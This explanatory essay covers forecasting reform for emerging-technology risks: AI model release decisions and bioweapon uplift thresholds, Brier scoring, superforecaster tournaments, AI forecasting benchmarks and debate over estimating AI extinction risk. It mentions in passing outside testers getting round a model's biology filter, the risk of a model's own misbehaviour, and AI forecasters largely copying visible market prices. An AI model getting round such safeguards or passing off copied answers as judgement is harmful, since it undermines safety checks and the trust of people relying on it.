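# Policy proposals for better forecasting and decisions on the risks of emerging technology

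## What is being proposed, and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting reform in technology policy tries to get governments and companies to write down their predictions as numbers with dates, and then check them. Reformers apply it mostly to technologies such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens, where there is little track record and waiting for one would be too dangerous. Officials and executives already act on predictions about both, but they rarely state them in a form that anyone could later mark right or wrong.

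In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic had a new model ready to release in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, had filters that block dangerous requests in biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5.1 was the same model with looser filters for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, puts the model at a level the company calls CB-1, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model can stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

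By the end of November the company had made a different choice about its next models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic had faced this dilemma before. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that, days before the release of an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff had warned Amodei that the model could help people create bioweapons without the right safeguards.

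Whether to release or delay a model depends on predictions of how many more people could make a dangerous pathogen with its help, how many of them would try, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* works through a similar chain, from the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, to the yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, to expected deaths. The last step multiplies the probability of an epidemic by the number of deaths it would cause. To use invented numbers, a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic that kills a million people adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. The case for delay also depends on predictions that have little to do with biology, such as whether the filters will be much better afterwards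 and whether a rival will release an equally capable model in the meantime.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because whether people can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. This is a good objection to a single number for "the risk from AI", but a weak one to forecasting, since a forecaster can give one probability for release with the current filters and another for release with better ones. A probability that assumes some other event occurs is called a conditional forecast.

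### The five proposals

Reformers would change how people make such decisions in five ways:

1. Governments would fund institutions that forecast technology risks and keep score of the results.
2. Public prediction markets would let people trade on those risks, so that anyone could look up a current probability.
3. Agencies and companies would pre-register forecasts, which means lodging them with a dated record before anyone knows the outcome, so that nobody can revise them afterwards.
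4. Officials choosing between policies would first get forecasts of what each one would change.
5. A law or company rule would set a forecast trigger, a probability above which the authority or company must act.

A forecast trigger would depend on how likely some event is, whereas the thresholds that AI companies already use, such as CB-2, describe what a model can do. Each systemic risk tier in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is likewise a defined level of dangerous capability.

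All five proposals need forecasts that somebody can score, and ordinary official language does not supply them.

### From words to numbers

Descriptions of the risk from Mythos 5.1 used words rather than numbers. Anthropic had "some uncertainty" about biology, and it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour as "low rather than very low". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model was "unlikely" to cross the CB-2 threshold, which could mean a 2 per cent chance or a 30 per cent chance. A directive requires US intelligence analysts to use set expressions of uncertainty, as fp21's survey of forecasting methods, *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, explains. In that scheme, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent. An intelligence analyst could therefore read the review as allowing a 45 per cent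 chance that the model can replace weapons experts, which is surely not what the reviewers meant. The reviewers also noted that the company's evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, so asking each of them for a number would have taken little effort.

Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania psychologist whose tournaments identified the most accurate human forecasters, said at a conference in June 2026 that experts use phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), he attributed this partly to incentives, because high-status experts who give explicit numbers can at best keep their standing, and they lose some if they turn out wrong. Readers have to supply the numbers themselves. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* cites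 research in which the middle half of people's interpretations of the word "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

The Bay of Pigs is the standard example of the danger of vague forecasts. Before the invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to evaluate the plan. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), they agreed among themselves that it had about a 30 per cent chance of success, but in writing they told Kennedy only that it had a "fair chance". Nobody can show that the number would have stopped the invasion, but Kennedy would have known what the chiefs believed. Perry World House's *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022), written with the US National Intelligence Council in mind, therefore begins its recommendations with the use of explicit percentages.

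A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that a stated event will happen by a stated date. The event needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for judging later whether it happened. To take an example from fp21, a judge could check whether the Russo-Ukrainian war's death toll for 2024 passed 100,000, but could not check an answer to "What's going to happen in the Russo-Ukrainian war?"

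For pathogens, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It also asked how that risk would change under various conditions. One condition, according to the study's abstract in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, was that AI models match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The epidemic question specifies the event, size and year, but to score the answers, somebody would still have to decide whose death count to use and who determines whether the epidemic was human-caused, which governments could dispute for years. If a condition is never met, nobody can score the forecast that depends on it.

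Large questions are easier to answer in parts. Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, suggests breaking every policy into the steps that have to go right and turning each step into a forecasting question. For a plan to arm Ukraine, forecasters would estimate how many weapons will arrive, how many units will learn to use them, and eventually how likely Russia is to retreat by a given date. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly breaks AI risk scenarios into quantities, and experts give a best guess and a range for each one separately. Because many of these experts have never worked with probabilities, they get carefully worded questions and calibration exercises, and experienced forecasters probe their reasoning.

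### Calibration, polls, tournaments and markets

One outcome is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If she gave an event a 20 per cent chance and it happened, she may have been wrong or just unlucky. The difference becomes clearer over many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she puts at 20 per cent happen about one time in five, those she puts at 70 per cent happen about seven times in ten, and so on.

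Calibration alone comes cheap, though. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces "30 per cent" every morning has excellent calibration and is no help to anyone deciding about an umbrella. Tetlock therefore names a second property of good forecasting, resolution, which is the ability to give high probabilities to the things that happen and low ones to the things that do not. (The word has no connection with resolution criteria.)

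In a prediction poll, a crowd of people state probabilities directly and an algorithm combines them, perhaps giving more weight to recent forecasts or to people with better records. In a forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same questions and the organisers rank them by a score. Superforecasters are people whom researchers have selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

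In a prediction market, participants buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 30 cents, observers read the price as a probability of 30 per cent. A trader who believes the true figure is 40 per cent expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders can stake money, and GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, points out that they can also stake reputation. A decision market is a set of prediction markets, each conditional on a different policy, and whoever runs it uses the prices to choose between the policies.

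### The Brier score

The usual way to score probability forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that weather forecasters were "playing the system", shading their forecasts to suit whatever formula their office used to grade them. Brier's remedy was a formula that gave them no reason to. In its simplest form it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

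where N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and anyone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters answer four invented questions about an AI release. One is vague and stays near the middle. The other is bold.

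| Question | Outcome | Vague forecaster | Squared error | Bold forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the company release the model for general use by 31 March? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Will outside testers publish a way round its biology filter by 30 April? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Will a rival's freely downloadable model match its score on a named virology test by 30 June? | No | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
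| Will a regulator order its withdrawal by 31 December? | No | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.1825 | | 0.1675 |

The bold forecaster wins narrowly, because one confident mistake was penalised almost as heavily as the vague forecaster's four errors together. If the testers had found no way round the filter, the bold forecaster's score would have risen to 0.3675, worse than answering 50 per cent throughout, and the vague forecaster would have won with 0.2325. So bold forecasts improve a score only if the forecaster is usually right when making them. Four questions are far too few to tell skill from luck. Nobody could score an expert who had called all four events "a distinct possibility".

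### Why honest reporting is the best strategy

Why square the error, when the plain difference between forecast and outcome would be simpler? Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance, and consider what happens if she reports some other number p. With probability 0.7 the event happens and her penalty is (1 − p)². With probability 0.3 it does not, and her penalty is p². Her expected penalty is

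0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

She cannot change the 0.21, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term is zero when p is 0.7 and positive everywhere else. Her expected penalty rises to 0.25 if she hedges and says 50 per cent, and to 0.30 if she exaggerates and says 100 per cent. For any belief q, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when she reports exactly what she believes.

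With the plain difference, her expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. This falls as her stated probability p rises, so she would minimise it by claiming to be certain. Her expected penalty would be 0.42 if she honestly said 70 per cent, but only 0.30 if she falsely said 100 per cent.

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. Brier noted that forecasters gain nothing under it by putting down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

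The guarantee applies to people whose only aim is the best expected score. In a tournament that pays only the winner, an average forecaster may have a better chance of winning by gambling on extreme forecasts. A company with a product to launch may value publishing a low risk estimate far more than getting a good score years later, and changing the scoring formula would not alter that preference.

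### Comparing scores

Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for every possible outcome, including both "rain" and "no rain". With two outcomes, this counts each error twice, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. In Brier's worked example, ten rain forecasts score 0.19. It rained on 30 per cent of the occasions, and a forecaster who said 30 per cent each time would have scored 0.42. On the 0 to 1 scale, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

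Some later studies kept the 0 to 2 scale, and others used a 0 to 1 scale. A score of 0.30 on the first equals 0.15 on the second, so a reader could wrongly conclude that it is worse than a 0.20 on the second. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that part of the statistical literature treats higher scores, rather than lower ones, as better. Scores also depend on difficulty, since anybody can score well on easy questions. Comparisons are safest between people who answered the same questions at the same time.

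Even then, the Brier score is poor at distinguishing between forecasts of rare events. If no human-caused epidemic occurs in 2028, a forecaster who said 1 per cent gets a penalty of 0.0001 and one who said 5 per cent gets 0.0025. The fivefold difference between the forecasts might be enough to decide whether a company should release a model, but the penalties differ by only 0.0024.

### Forecasting and foresight

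Many governments already have offices that study the future, but these mostly practice foresight rather than forecasting in this sense. fp21 describes foresight as concerned with what may happen, and forecasting with what will. Foresight methods include horizon scanning, which is a systematic search for early signs of important change, and scenario planning, in which a group invents a few contrasting futures and asks how its present plans would fare in each. The group often creates four futures by combining two possible outcomes for each of two uncertainties.

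A health ministry worried about engineered pathogens might build four scenarios from the answers to two questions: whether anyone can download the most capable AI models, and whether firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers. It might then find that it has no plan for the worst scenario, which would be useful to know. But the scenarios have no probabilities attached, so nobody can score the exercise for accuracy, and its organisers would say that accuracy was never the aim. The US Coast Guard's scenario programme, Project Evergreen, has looked 15 to 25 years ahead, and few people would trust a probability for events that far away anyway.

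Horizon scanning can overlap with forecasting. In a 2009 European Union scan, analysts collected 370 issues and asked 270 outside experts to rate them for relevance, novelty and probability. A major war by 2020 was rated "unlikely", a judgement with a date but no numerical probability.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed another approach, called robust decision making, for cases where the parties to a decision cannot agree on probabilities. Analysts simulate policies in a very large number of plausible futures and look for a policy that does tolerably well in most of them. This is the natural alternative for people who think probabilities for new technologies are guesswork, although it can still involve such probabilities. In an early application to climate policy, analysts simulated 1,611 futures but still assigned probabilities to two of the uncertain inputs before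 reaching their conclusion.

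## Whether structured forecasting beats ordinary expert judgement

All five proposals assume that structured forecasting is more accurate than the analysis governments already have. In structured forecasting, people give probabilities, which are combined by a rule and scored against outcomes. The best evidence comes from questions that resolve within about a year, because researchers can score hundreds of those within the length of a grant. Much of this evidence originated in a contest that US intelligence agencies paid for in the early 2010s.

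### The intelligence tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme from 2010 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Each team recruited its own forecasters and chose how to combine their answers, and IARPA scored all the teams on the same measure. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year.

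The project also ran experiments inside the contest, which are more informative than its victory. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions that stayed open for an average of 102 days. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive training in probability, training in scenarios or no training. They also randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, to join a team of up to 25, or to trade in a prediction market. Volunteers who answered enough questions were paid $150 regardless of how well they did. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups probably came from the methods and not from the kinds of people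 who prefer them.

Training took about 45 minutes. The probability module taught people to begin with a base rate (how often similar events have happened before), then to average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Over four years of tournaments, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 12 per cent better than untrained ones, a large gain for so little training. But scenario training, which closely resembled what intelligence analysts already received, helped active participants in the first year about as much as probability training did (11 per cent against 10). Mellers and colleagues, who also counted less active participants, found a small advantage for probability training. Government analysts who have already had the usual training might therefore gain less than the volunteers did.

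Working in teams helped more. Team members shared news articles and debated each other's reasons, and on average they were 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. After the first year, the researchers put the best 2 per cent of forecasters, 60 people, in five elite teams. These were the original superforecasters. Their scores did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the forecasters had merely been lucky. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, likewise found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time.

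The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used the 0 to 2 scale, so the figures here are half of theirs.

| Group | Forecasts made in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
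| In a team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were slightly more accurate in the first week of a question than untrained people working alone were in the last week. For a government, that could mean learning something weeks earlier. The raw averages are a slightly imperfect comparison because forecasters chose their own questions, but superforecasters were also much more accurate when the researchers compared people on the same question. It is harder to tell how much of their success came from selection and how much from working with each other, because every superforecaster was selected and worked with others.

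The project's other advantage was the way it combined forecasts. Its best algorithm weighted people's latest forecasts by their records and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. The last step, called extremising, may look like cheating, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose that several forecasters each hold a different piece of evidence for an event, and each says 70 per cent. Someone who had all the evidence would be more confident than any of them, so the average of 70 per cent is too timid. A common formula replaces the average p with

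pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is a number greater than 1. If a is 2, then 70 per cent becomes 84 per cent. If the forecasters had all read the same newspaper, the same step would make them overconfident, so the right value of a has to come from past questions.

AI Impacts reports that, with all of this together, the project beat the tournament's control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, and its university rivals by 30 to 70 per cent. Prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20 per cent, but teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30 per cent.

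### Comparisons with intelligence analysts

None of those rivals was an intelligence analyst. The popular claim that superforecasters beat analysts with access to secrets by about 30 per cent comes from a separate comparison with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts traded points on a classified network. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

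*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a research review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), calls the popular claim that superforecasters beat the classified prediction market a misconception. The Good Judgment Project's best algorithm did have an error score about 35 per cent lower than the market's. But it drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, and the reviewers knew of no study that had tested superforecasters alone against the market. The project's researchers had also picked that algorithm after seeing how about twenty algorithms performed, which exaggerates its advantage, although several others came within 2 per cent of it.

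When the project's volunteers traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the volunteers' well-known advantage over the analysts therefore seems to come from how their forecasts were combined, and less from better knowledge. This should encourage governments, because an agency could keep its analysts, ask them for probabilities and combine the answers with a better formula.

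The market also did not necessarily show how well experts can forecast on their own subjects, because analysts could trade on any question. A specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble.

A prediction market is a structured method, while ordinary intelligence analysis is a written report, usually without numbers. In the most direct test of the two, researchers took 41 highly regarded intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014 and turned statements in them into 99 questions for a prediction market. Five experienced analysts then read the reports and estimated the probability that each report implied for its questions. On average, the market's probabilities missed the outcome by 30 percentage points and the analysts' estimates missed it by 42. The traders had fresher news, because they got the questions at least 13 days after the reports came out. But when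 the analysts took later events into account, their estimates still missed by 39 points.

This test is weak because readers had to guess what probabilities the reports implied. For 22 of the 83 questions with two or more readers, the guesses differed by at least 50 percentage points. As technicalities and colleagues mention, the psychologist David Mandel later found that readers' accuracy when interpreting the reports was almost perfectly correlated with the accuracy of their own opinions (0.98 across the five readers). The readers were analysts themselves, and the numerical forecasts they had each made alone before opening the reports were about as accurate as the market's. The experiment is therefore better evidence that readers cannot reliably work out an analyst's forecast from a written report than that markets forecast better than analysts.

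Written analysis can score well for accuracy. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports. Of these, 2,013 used expressions such as "likely" that they could translate into numbers. Those forecasts were very well calibrated and good at separating what happened from what did not. If anything, they were too cautious, which a formula like the one for extremising can easily correct. However, more than two-fifths of the forecasts collected were not scored.

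US agencies have no similar record. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, found that the US intelligence community did not systematically check its estimates, so nobody could say whether its reputation for getting things wrong was deserved or came from a few notorious cases.

Few studies compare forecasters with experts in other fields. In the best study that technicalities and colleagues found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which is unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3 per cent better.

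The case for structured forecasting is therefore strong when the alternative is similar people working without training, teams or a good formula, but much weaker when it is a competent analyst who gives a numerical forecast. Reformers could reasonably reply that most governments lack this second alternative because they rarely ask for numerical forecasts.

### Machine forecasters

A forecasting tournament takes hundreds of people and months of work. AI systems can now produce the same kind of forecast in minutes, and by mid-2026 the best of them were close to the best human forecasters on short-range questions. Most of the dispute over how close they were is about a test called ForecastBench.

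The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems for probabilities of events that have not happened yet, so, as the research group Epoch AI points out, the systems cannot have seen the answers in their training data. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates by filling in templates from public data on subjects such as armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices. A template might ask whether a share price will be higher on a given date than it is today. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Participants see the platform's own probability for each market question from ten days before their forecasts are due.

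*Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts the benchmark's first results, in which superforecasters were well ahead. Their Brier score was 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the general public. The best AI models scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 when they could not.

By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters in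 the preliminary results.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", because a real difference could still exist. For Cassi, the institute reports a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41 per cent of the time. The institute says its results fit parity better than they fit the machine being more accurate.

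### The dispute over parity

The human forecasts in the comparison are old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the benchmark's questions once, in July 2024, while AI companies have kept entering better systems ever since. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament project, adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Its forecasters normally work in teams, and the ACE experiments found that teams help. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment objects that the results of another one-off exercise would also become outdated.

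A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that it was unfair to compare a single AI model with the median of a crowd, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one of its members. This objection was fair for the early results, but it applies less to Cassi, whose system is made up of several models.

The people and the machines also answered different questions, which can make comparing their scores very misleading. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.135 on questions from Metaculus, where lower is better. That is better than the 0.149 of a human crowd in one earlier study but worse than the 0.121 of a crowd in another, so whether o3 outperformed the public depends on which questions the public answered. Lu also compared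 models with expert forecasters from Metaculus, and the experts did clearly better.

ForecastBench tries to correct for this on market questions by subtracting the market's own squared error. The superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 resolved market questions was 0.0830, and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220, on later questions. The benchmark then converts these to a scale on which 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50 per cent earns 50. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported a human lead on market questions of 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters were at 75.6 and Cassi at 76.6. The superforecasters' published score fell, even though their forecasts dated from 2024, because the conversion depends on the average difficulty of all the questions, which had risen.

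Subtracting the market's error is only fair if the market is as easy to beat on hard questions as on easy ones. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, found that this is not true for the average entry. But correcting for the mix of questions that superforecasters answered moved their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the problem is small. The correction cannot show whether the markets became harder to beat after 2024, which would make Cassi's result more impressive than it looks.

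The most damaging objection is that forecasters might only be repeating the market price they can see. According to Good Judgment, the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price, came closest to beating the market. These results undermine the human benchmark as much as the claim that machines have passed a demanding test of judgement.

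However, Dominus's test is somewhat harsher than it sounds. It scores entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due, but participants saw a price that was ten days older and less accurate. A system with web access could have looked up the new price, while the others were compared with a price they never saw. Even so, by Dominus's count, three-quarters of the leaderboard entries would have done at least as well by copying the older price.

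The benchmark's own simple models score 68.1 on the 100-point scale when given the market price, less than the 70.9 they would earn by copying it unchanged. Without the price they score 51.5, barely better than answering 50 per cent to every question. This matters for policy because officials will often want forecasts on questions that no market covers.

A Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions gave a similar result. According to Good Judgment's summary, an AI system only matched the market, and its written reasoning cited market trackers as a main source. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on those decisions.

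### People and machines on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids two of these problems by asking people and machines the same questions during the same season. It also hides the professionals' forecasts from the machines, or "bots". In its contest for the first part of 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots both answered 99 questions. Each team's forecast was usually the median of its members' forecasts.

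The professionals narrowly beat the bots. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, on a scale where zero is a tie and negative scores mean the professionals did better. In the previous contest, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03. Good Judgment's statement in July that the professionals had led every contest "by a large margin" fits the earlier contests but not this one.

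The best single bot still did worse than the professional team, scoring −4.51 against it, and nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot individually. Adding bots to a team helped only up to a point, and teams of 30 or more did worse than teams of ten. The bots did best on questions that asked for a quantity, but there were only 21 of those, so the result could easily be luck.

People took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, and a bot came third. Scott Alexander, who reports the result in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, judges that the best people and the best bots are too close to tell apart. This seems about right for questions that resolve within a few months.

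Alexander quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events, which no forecaster can remove. Alexander expects the next year or two to show whether they are right. Policymakers need not wait for the answer, because a machine that only equals a superforecaster is already far cheaper.

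### What cheap accuracy would change

When Alexander tried one company's forecasting system, it read 212 sources, took five minutes and used $8 of credits. He estimates that hiring a team of human superforecasters for a question costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. If machine forecasts are nearly as good, a government has little reason to spend most of a forecasting budget on producing probabilities for short-range questions.

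Choosing the questions would still take a lot of work. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. That question wouldn't help a health ministry that is considering making DNA suppliers screen their customers. The ministry might want to know how many suppliers will screen voluntarily by next December, and what share of test orders for dangerous sequences will get through anyway. Somebody has to talk to the officials, find out what would change their minds and turn it into a question with a date.

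Checking the answers costs money too. ForecastBench can resolve its dataset questions automatically because the answers appear in public databases, which probably helps explain why machines do best on those questions. No public database records how often terrorists ask chatbots for help. For the test against intelligence reports, government reviewers had to go over the vague terms in each question, and the market's administrators still threw out two questions because they could not tell what had happened. An AI company's forecast about its own unreleased model would need a judge with access to the company's records.

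Public money could also pay for regular comparisons with human forecasters, so that agencies know whether the machine forecasts they rely on are still accurate, particularly where the machine has no market price to use. These uses would leave less money for buying forecasts, but agencies need little for that. At $8 each, $1 million would buy 125,000 forecasts, and few agencies could write even 1,000 questions whose answers would affect a decision.

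## Whether the risks of new technology can be forecast

Nearly all of this accuracy, human or machine, is in forecasts of the next few months. A government deciding how strictly to regulate AI or virus research also wants to know about disasters that have never happened and may be decades away. Someone who has been right about 200 elections and ceasefires may be no better than anyone else at forecasting the end of the world.

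### The objection to probabilities of catastrophe

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). It concerns estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which AI safety advocates often cite to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind people publishing such estimates, but they argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a bare "10 per cent" is not one. In their view, the forecaster has to show where the number came from, and there are only three possible sources.

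One way to forecast a risk is to look at past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a class is harder for political events, though a Greek exit from the euro could count as another case of a country leaving an international agreement. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

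A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can also use physics and some nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI, because the main unknowns are future inventions and how governments will respond to them.

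Narayanan and Kapoor question whether a forecaster's record is a good reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk. They doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to extinction, and they add that mistakes about rare events barely affect a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. F knows every true probability. G knows them too but never gives a forecast below 1 per cent, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They estimate that it would take about a trillion questions for the Brier score to have a 95 per cent chance of ranking F above G.

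This number is so large mainly because F and G answer different questions in the example, so luck affects each score separately. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and about 80,000 questions are enough. Only the 1 per cent of those questions that concern very rare events make any difference, so an organiser who asked only those would need roughly 800. That would be a lot of work but possible for industrial accidents, for example. Human extinction has no set of 800 comparable events, so the lack of comparable cases is a more fundamental problem than the number of questions that scoring requires.

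### Replies to the objection

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, answers that people who refuse to give numbers are still forecasting. (Hickman worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and then at Metaculus.) Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. One of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why governments should look for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but not require that those policies also help if it is high.

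This is a fair criticism of their policy advice. They respond that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. But a government that leaves a dangerous technology alone also imposes a risk on people who reasonably fear it, and no forecast can settle whether the government should give more weight to that risk or to the loss of freedom.

Hickman also argues that changes in a forecast are informative. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent. It rose to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while news outlets were still publishing headlines suggesting that Russia would not invade. The forecasts were more useful than the headlines. However, wars have many precedents, and this question resolved in weeks, so the example does not answer an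 objection to forecasting extinction.

Her most promising idea is to identify people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress and trust their long-run predictions less. Researchers can test this, and they have a first result from a tournament that began in 2022.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were about half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They made forecasts on 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about 2050 or 2100. Over four stages they forecast individually, joined teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. They could earn money for persuading others as well as for accuracy. The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than a tenth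 of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as a population below 5,000.

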